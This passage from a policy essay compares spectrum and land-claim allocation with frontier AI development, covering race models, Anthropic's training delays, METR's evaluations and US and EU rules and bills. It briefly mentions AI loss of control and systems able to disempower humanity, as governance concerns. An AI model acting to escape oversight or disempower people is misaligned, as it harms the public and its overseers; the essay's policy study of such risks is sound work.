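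Competition among the bidders wiped out the discounts. According to Bazelon and colleagues, they paid $1.35 per megahertz per person covered, while larger companies had paid $0.51 for comparable licenses. Two winners defaulted almost immediately. Pocket Communications, the second-largest winner, sought bankruptcy protection in 1997 while owing $1.3 billion, and NextWave, the largest, followed in 1998. The FCC tried to take back NextWave's licenses, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law prevented it. By then much of the spectrum had been idle for years.

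The loans did more harm than the reserve. A company that has put little of its own money down can bid high, keep the profit if the license gains value and walk away if it doesn't. The problem was easy to miss because so many small companies won licenses. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* quotes the commission's boast in 1997 that 484 of 608 license winners belonged to the favored groups, but that figure doesn't show how many of them could run a network.

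Bidding credits on their own also attract large companies disguised as small ones. In an auction that ended in January 2015, two little-known firms, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, made winning bids totaling $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in small-business credits. DISH Network, a satellite television company, held an 85 percent stake in each. The FCC decided that DISH effectively controlled both firms and refused the credits, and the litigation lasted until 2022. To prevent such arrangements, a regulator has to examine an applicant's revenue, who finances it, and who makes its decisions. This would be especially important in AI, where small developers often depend on a large company for money and computing power.

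### Caps on holdings and duties to use

A regulator can limit how much any one company holds instead of helping newcomers. In 1994 the FCC capped each company at 45 of the 180 megahertz then available for mobile service in an area, which left room for at least four competitors. A cap is easier to enforce than a bidding credit because the regulator doesn't have to decide which companies count as small. The main objection is that it may stop a successful company from growing. *A General Framework for Competitive Analysis in Wireless Telecommunications* argued that carriers might need more than 45 megahertz as they added data services, and that the risk of monopoly without the cap was near zero. The FCC ended the cap in 2003. The paper was right about data, but its estimate of the risk looks too optimistic, because mergers later left three national companies with most American customers.

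Use-it-or-lose-it rules are meant to stop companies from hoarding permits. Holders of the larger mobile licenses had to offer service to a third of the people in their area within five years and two-thirds within ten. These rules make it costly to hold a license only for resale, but they have the same weakness as work requirements on mining claims. Weyl and Zhang observe that the right investment depends on local details that officials seldom know.

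Use-it-or-lose-it rules can be wasteful. At many busy airports, an airline must normally use 80 percent of its takeoff and landing slots or lose them the next season. Regulators relaxed the threshold during the pandemic, but Lufthansa still expected to operate about 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to keep its slots. A similar rule for AI training licenses could lead a developer to start a large training run before it was ready.

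### A license with a standing price

Weyl and Zhang's depreciating license is a way to discourage hoarding without telling holders what to do. In *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017) describe a version that never expires but requires the holder to declare a price and pay a yearly fee, such as 10 percent of that price. The holder must sell the license to anyone willing to pay the declared price.

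Suppose a license is worth $100 million to its holder. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that a better user appears. That user is equally likely to value the license at $120 million or $160 million. The table shows the holder's position for one year, in millions of dollars.

| Declared price | Chance of a sale | Expected gain from selling | Fee at 10% | Result after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
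| 120 | 20% | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| 160 | 10% | 6 | 16 | −10 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Without a fee, the holder would ask for 160, because a 10 percent chance of gaining 60 is worth more than a 20 percent chance of gaining 20. A newcomer willing to pay only 120 would be turned away, even if they could put the license to better use than the holder. With the fee, the holder does better to ask for 120, and either newcomer can buy. A holder who names 200 to keep everyone out pays 20 a year. Unlike the flat fee on a mining claim, this fee rises with the price the holder names.

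The fee rate is hard to get right. At 10 percent, raising the declared price by $1 million costs the holder $100,000 a year and brings in an extra $1 million only if someone buys the license. When the fee rate is higher than the chance of a sale, the holder gains by lowering the price, possibly below what the license is worth to them. Someone who would make worse use of the license could then buy it.

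Weyl and Zhang later replaced the declared price with regular auctions, partly because too high a fee does less damage under auctions. At each auction, a fixed share of the license goes back to the government. If the share is 30 percent and the auction price is $120 million, a newcomer who wins pays $84 million to the old holder and $36 million to the government. If the old holder wins, they keep the license and pay the government $36 million.

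If no share goes back, the license is permanent, and the holder has every reason to invest in it but also to hold out for too high a price. If 100 percent goes back, the license is a short rental, so the holder bids honestly but has no reason to make improvements that would benefit the next user equally. Weyl and Zhang prove, under fairly general assumptions, that the best share is always between the two. In their numerical illustration it is about 34 percent, and the total benefit rises by only about 2 percent.

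The loss is greatest for slow projects, because the holder's stake shrinks at every auction before the project pays off. If 10 percent goes back each year, a holder keeps only about 53 percent of the benefit from an improvement that takes five years to mature. Weyl and Zhang also assume that new buyers keep arriving. They warn that their results may not hold when the same few companies meet in repeated auctions and could learn to punish or accommodate one another. An auction of AI training licenses would probably have this problem, because there are so few developers at the frontier.

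## Is the contest to build frontier AI a first-possession race?

A company that trains the world's most capable AI model gains no legal right to stop others from training one just as good. Legally, the contest is closer to open access than to a mining claim. Developers may still rush, as homesteaders did, if being first gives them something valuable that latecomers can't get.

### What the first developer wins

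Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that patents and secrecy probably won't protect a leading developer for long. They point out that Google and Amazon built their businesses on technology that competitors understood throughout their rise. They think early AI developers are more likely to stay ahead by controlling complementary assets, the other things a company needs to profit from an idea, such as computing power and private data. Some of these assets grow with success, because people who use a model generate information that helps improve it. The researchers expected a few companies to dominate general-purpose models and most newcomers to be limited to building applications on top of them.

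Revenue matters for a similar reason, since it pays for the computing power to train the next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Investors also reward leaders. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record.

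None of this has made a lead permanent. OpenAI won a large prize by being early. ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023, long before its rivals had anything comparable. But that lead didn't keep a later company from growing faster. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had since been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's about tenfold.

### How a lead buys safety

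*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

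A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

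s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing. That level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut that chance to 50 percent.

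This resembles Lueck's result that a farmer with a large advantage does not need to hurry. But when the advantage is small, a farmer who hurries loses income, while an AI team that hurries also endangers everyone else.

When capabilities are known, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The risk would be lower, at 50 and 80 percent, if no team knew anyone's capability, including its own.

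### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers release one model after another and can react to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

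The outcome depends on the disaster rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, β the rate at which they fall with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and racing at every opportunity is not an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

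In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate is 0.9. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety would each earn 0.40 for every unit of starting profit if both paced, and about 0.345 if both raced. But neither firm can bring about joint pacing alone, and a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 0.340.

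Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only alarm them, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, which may deter a rival from speeding up. AI development is a continuing contest, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide, at least where someone can check progress without sharing the research.

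Tan (2025) presents a more pessimistic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose deploying a powerful AI carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every developer loses 100, and success is worth 10 to whoever deploys first. Going first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Letting a rival go first is worth −20, because the catastrophe is just as likely and there is no prize. If the loss were 1,000 instead, the figures would be −192 and −200. Going first is better by 8 in both cases, so a larger catastrophe does not deter developers from going first.

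This reasoning holds only if the risk is the same whichever developer goes first and however long it waits. If waiting gave safety research enough time to cut the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent, a developer that would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe would wait, because its expected payoff would be −150 instead of −192. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reduce the danger by slowing down, so a higher risk favors pacing. Tan's assumption is most plausible for a developer that expects a reckless rival to deploy soon whatever it does.

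### How much could the race matter?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the problem using a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field. Laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A laboratory that reaches the final stage earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

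With N laboratories, each will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, so the threshold for three laboratories is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a rule bound all three, the delay would have to lower the hazard by only 0.25 percent, because delaying together leaves their odds of winning unchanged.

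| Case | Computing used for capability research | Months to surpass human experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three, with a prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The results are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that developers are racing. It does show that if they are moving this fast, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses are not enough to explain their speed, and competition for the prize must be adding a lot to it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it by 21 points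 instead of 69.

Gan's result is less encouraging when only one laboratory slows down. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

People may also race harder than these models predict. In Armstrong's model, the second team gives up once the leader's advantage is large enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested pairs of people in a simplified race, where unsafe development was faster and paid more. Participants often chose unsafe development, even in the version with the highest personal risk, and falling behind made them more inclined to choose it. The experiment is a weak guide to companies with boards and investors,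 but it is a reason not to assume that a losing developer will become more careful.

### Are developers racing?

Haddock's settler races by moving before the date he would choose if the land were already his. The equivalent evidence for AI would be developers going faster than they would if their rivals agreed to wait. Fast development alone is not evidence of a race, since a company with no rivals would also use better tools as they arrived.

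Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come close to admitting this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. This implies that slowing down alone would put a developer at a disadvantage. Amodei has an interest in rules that bind competitors, so the statement isn't neutral. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also conceded that a company trying to set a good example from the front speeds up the whole field, which is less convenient for him.

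METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. This estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

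METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative before publication. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. The removal makes the estimate harder to check, but it also suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals are close enough to benefit from the information.

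METR also reviewed Anthropic's August account of the risks of automating its research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Competitive pressure tempts a developer to decide that it hasn't reached such a threshold yet. The question was close, so METR's disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic gave in to that temptation, but it is a reason to have an outsider check.

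### Anthropic's voluntary delays

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as people intend). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

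Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

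In the simplest first-possession race, a settler who waits six weeks loses the land to someone else. Anthropic's decision to wait therefore suggests that the AI contest leaves a developer some room to be careful, as Armstrong's model predicts for a team with a lead. Gan's numbers also support this. With three level competitors, a six-week delay would reduce a laboratory's chance of winning from 33 percent to about 31 percent if the others didn't change their plans.

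Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, and a single day is limited evidence, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company would lose its position over six weeks.

However, the delays are small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic is now advancing twice as fast as before, it can make up six weeks of progress at the old pace in three weeks. It can also keep improving its existing models while it waits. The 14-day rule is more interesting as a precedent than for the delay it causes, because it applies at the point where one model starts speeding up work on the next.

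### How long does a lead last?

Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that let others run a model, so the lead over Chinese models gives a rough idea of how soon similar abilities become widely available. These are one executive's estimates, and a short lead makes Anthropic's sacrifice look larger, but they fit the record of companies overtaking one another.

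A company's lead over other frontier developers is much less secure than its place among them. Few companies train frontier models, so Azoulay and colleagues were probably right that the need for computing power would keep most out. But a newcomer with enough money could still enter. Less than two years after its founding in 2023, xAI trained the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations.

If leads last only months, the contest resembles a fishery more than a homestead. A developer that releases the best model wins customers for a while, then has to compete for them again with its next model. In Lueck's terms, it captures part of a flow without gaining the stock. This would explain why developers still hurry even though no lead has proved permanent.

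AI that speeds up AI research could change this. A leader might start three months ahead of a rival that is improving at the same rate. If only the leader's pace then doubles, its lead will grow to 15 months after a year, measured at the rival's pace. If the rival gets the same help three months later, it will remain three months behind, although the capability gap will have doubled. Amodei wrote in September that the acceleration was happening across the industry, which is closer to the second case. But a developer that expects the first case has a reason to treat the next few months as a race for the whole stock.

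### Which lessons from mining still apply?

Any number of developers can use the same training method, whereas gold that one miner takes is gone for everyone else. Racing in AI therefore has benefits that a land rush lacks. Nobody received the income that Haddock's settler gave up, but AI users gain when developers compete on price. Todd thinks competition from freely available models tends to keep prices below what the models are worth. An AI race therefore does not necessarily waste the entire prize, whereas a race between equal settlers does. Haddock's point about timing still applies, because a developer that waits to finish testing may lose customers to one that does not.

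Sharing ideas could even end the race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. Gan acknowledges that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the leading companies are unlikely to share their findings this way soon.

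AI developers can also learn from the leader, which miners couldn't do once someone had fenced off a vein. A released model shows competitors what is possible, and they can study how it behaves. This should make being first less valuable and reduce the incentive to race, but it also means the leader soon has to race again. Alaska's crab fisheries are therefore a closer precedent than the California gold camps. Boats there kept racing under a license program, and capping the number of AI developers probably wouldn't stop the developers from racing either.

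The most important difference is that outsiders bear most of the harm if something goes badly wrong. The losses from a race for farmland stop growing once settlers have spent what the land is worth. The harm from a dangerous AI model has no such limit, because developers weigh only their own losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, those losses are future profits, and even Gan's common rule serves the laboratories' joint interests rather than the public's.

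For the same reason, secure rights, the usual cure for a race, would be only a partial solution. A farmer with secure title can wait for the date that is best for both the farmer and society. An AI developer with no rivals would have less reason to hurry, but it could still accept a risk that the public would refuse. Secure rights might slow the race, as individual quotas did for halibut, but the government would also have to set safety conditions for using those rights.

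## What permission does a frontier developer need today, and what do bills propose?

As of December 2026, a company with enough chips and money can train a frontier model in the United States without anyone's permission, but releasing it is harder. Since June, the federal government has held back models from two leading developers under an officially voluntary arrangement. Lawmakers and the head of one of those developers have proposed firmer rules, some of which would also cover training.

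### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at hacking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified assessment of their hacking ability, not a compute threshold. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

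The order places no conditions on training and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

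Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally govern what foreigners can obtain, but these ended public access to the models altogether. On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch by July 8. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order had called for, but declined to publish it.

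The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a license, though no single step creates one. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can have it. After June 12, every developer also knew what might happen to a company that displeased those officials. The center infers this threat from the order of events, and OpenAI might have agreed to a staged release without it. The center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But by July, one of the largest AI companies was waiting for permission to release a model.

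The arrangement is hard to assess as a way of allocating permits because nobody outside it knows the standard. It sets no known limit on the number of models and no known order of priority. A company that can't see the tests can't prepare for them, which favors developers with good contacts in government. The center worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, release its own. The old radio hearings had similar weaknesses, but applicants could attend them.

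The review also does little to slow the race to train, because a developer can keep using a held-back model to build the next one.

### State and European rules

State laws require disclosure but let developers decide whether to train a model. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

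The European Union goes further. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate such models, restrict their sale or have them withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer needs no approval to start training, and the duties apply only if it puts the model on the European market.

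### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic has asked for much stricter rules than these. Shortly after Trump signed the order, Amodei argued that the government should require testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic also wanted developers to report on their risks at least every six months, and a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

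In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
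- The government would pace the frontier, blocking models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei would let the government stop internal training as well as public releases if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent the secret and arbitrary decisions that critics see in the current arrangement. His proposal is weaker than a license because a developer could go ahead unless officials stopped it.

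Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block but expects constant disputes over its use because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, would still rather have the government make these judgments than the companies. Any license that depends on a safety standard faces this difficulty, because nobody can test whether a training run is safe as well as an examiner can test whether someone can park a car.

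The waiting period is easier to enforce. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. The wait restricts only the use of a finished model in research on its successors, not training or release. Suppose one developer finishes a model on day 0 and a rival finishes an equally good one on day 30. With a 60-day wait, the first could use its model for research from day 60 and the second from day 90. The leader would still be 30 days ahead, so developers would have a reason to finish first, but each round of improvement would take longer.

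The effect would depend on how the law defined "more capable". If it meant better than the best model in the industry, the rival's model might not count, and the rival could start using it on day 30, a month before the leader. A rule meant to slow everyone would then mainly help the second-placed company. If it meant better than the developer's own previous model, both companies would have to wait.

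A waiting period would probably cause only a modest delay. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent. They suggest that the waiting period alone would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing.

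### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with two other Republicans and three Democrats as cosponsors. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and divides developers by size. The money thresholds cover the previous three years and include a developer's affiliates.

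| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register before developing or deploying; publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
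| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months |

A large developer may not develop a frontier model without a current registration, but to register it only has to give its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that does so. Registration is therefore more like recording a mining claim than getting a license to train, though it gives the company no right against anyone else. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is roughly 1 percent of what the smallest company in this tier spends on AI.

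The bill licenses only the evaluators. To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for judging whether a developer has controlled catastrophic risks. The evaluator recommends corrections, and the developer must explain within 14 days what it will do about them. A bad report doesn't automatically stop a training run, but an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

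The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. This power covers frontier developers of any size. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew the final order by making a new finding. A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and someone who willfully broke it could go to prison for ten years.

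Since leads in a race last only months, a 135-day order could make the leader lose its place. That gives developers a strong reason to avoid creating an imminent danger, and also a reason to hide one, so the outside evaluator's duty to refer such cases is important. But the secretary couldn't issue an order just because a developer was moving recklessly fast. The danger would have to be present or impending, and by then slowing down might not help.

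The bill would also limit the president by making emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could challenge a final order in court. These limits would make it harder to repeat what happened to Anthropic in June, although a future administration might claim some other ground for its controls.

States, meanwhile, could no longer impose new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Amodei disagrees. He wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

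### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more drastic bill in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

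*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Of the proposals covered here, only this one would create a true release license.

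The definition is the bill's weakest point. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. It would be hard to argue that models that solve famous mathematical problems and do days of programming work are clearly below human performance across a broad range of tasks. If the ban covered current models, the leading companies would lose their main products, and if it didn't, the pause would protect those companies by stopping anyone else from catching up. Developers who expected a pause would also have a reason to finish their largest training runs before it began, just as prospectors staked land that British Columbia seemed likely to close.

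Neither bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Their prospects could change because Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*).

### How the rules and proposals compare

| Rule or proposal | Training | Release | Limit on numbers | Effect of arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
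| Federal practice since June | No control | Informal approval | None known | None known |
| State laws | No approval needed | Disclosure | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None | None |
| Amodei's principles | Government can block | Government can block | None | First model trained may be first out of the waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration for large developers; emergency orders | Registration for large developers; emergency orders | None | None |
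| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence banned; other advanced AI paused | Federal approval after the pause | Zero for superintelligence, otherwise none | Pause could preserve existing leads |

None of these would cap the number of companies allowed to train frontier models, and none would give permits to whoever applied first or had trained the most in the past. Companies would therefore have no scarce permits to hoard or resell, and there would be nothing to grandfather. The leading companies could still gain from the cost of complying with the rules or from influence over the officials who apply them.

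### Would licensing protect the leaders?

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that allowing only licensed companies to build the best models would concentrate the industry among a few companies. Thousands of applications would then share the same security flaws because they ran on the same model. License holders would also gain political influence, since they could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

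Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the rule would be unenforceable. They argued that malicious developers would ignore it and that falling costs would soon let too many people train models for anyone to police. They cited Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, which its developer trained on 384 chips in two months at an estimated cost of less than $1 million.

The point about cost applies to models of a given ability. It is weaker against a license for frontier models, because the frontier keeps moving and still takes more computing power than most companies can afford. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a compute threshold might be more practical, but said it would gain a few years at most. That is a serious objection if the goal is to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for good, but a few years would be very valuable for letting safety research catch up. Their argument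 about concentration is more troubling for supporters of licensing, especially if the license is expensive or officials have wide discretion over it.

Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and creating an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

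The cartel worry is reasonable, because if the leading companies agreed to delay new models, they could keep selling their existing ones for longer with less competition. But Sacks's alternative leaves each company to slow down alone, which the race discourages. In Gan's model, laboratories are far more willing to accept a delay when the same rule binds their rivals. A law that applied to every frontier developer would have this benefit without a private agreement between competitors.

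Anthropic's conduct gives this reply some support, because its 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. A skeptic could answer that Anthropic would say the same if it only wanted to hold back its rivals, but a waiting period would be a poor way to do that because it would most restrict the companies with the newest models. The power to block training is more likely to lead to regulatory capture, because a well-connected company could lobby officials to use it against others.

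Product liability gives a company too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth, because it can't pay more than that in damages. Courts also act only after someone has suffered harm. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and he opposes protecting a company from lawsuits merely because it complied with the rules, so Sacks's objection that approval would replace liability doesn't apply to his proposal. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposal outside Anthropic.

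The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also answer the charge of capture by exempting small firms. Rep. Obernolte's office argues in a statement that tying the rules to heavy AI spending lets smaller companies continue building their technology. The tiers do put the greatest burden on the companies with the most money. A newcomer could train a model above the compute threshold and still avoid the yearly audit and the licensed evaluator until it grew.

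But the bill can exempt companies that it should cover. A developer must pass both financial thresholds to count as large, so a company that had spent $5 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would be exempt from registration and audits, unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold. Such a company might race harder than any other because it would depend entirely on a future model. The bill would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods someday allowed a small company to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, even the secretary's emergency powers wouldn't apply.

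## How would capped or priced training permits work?

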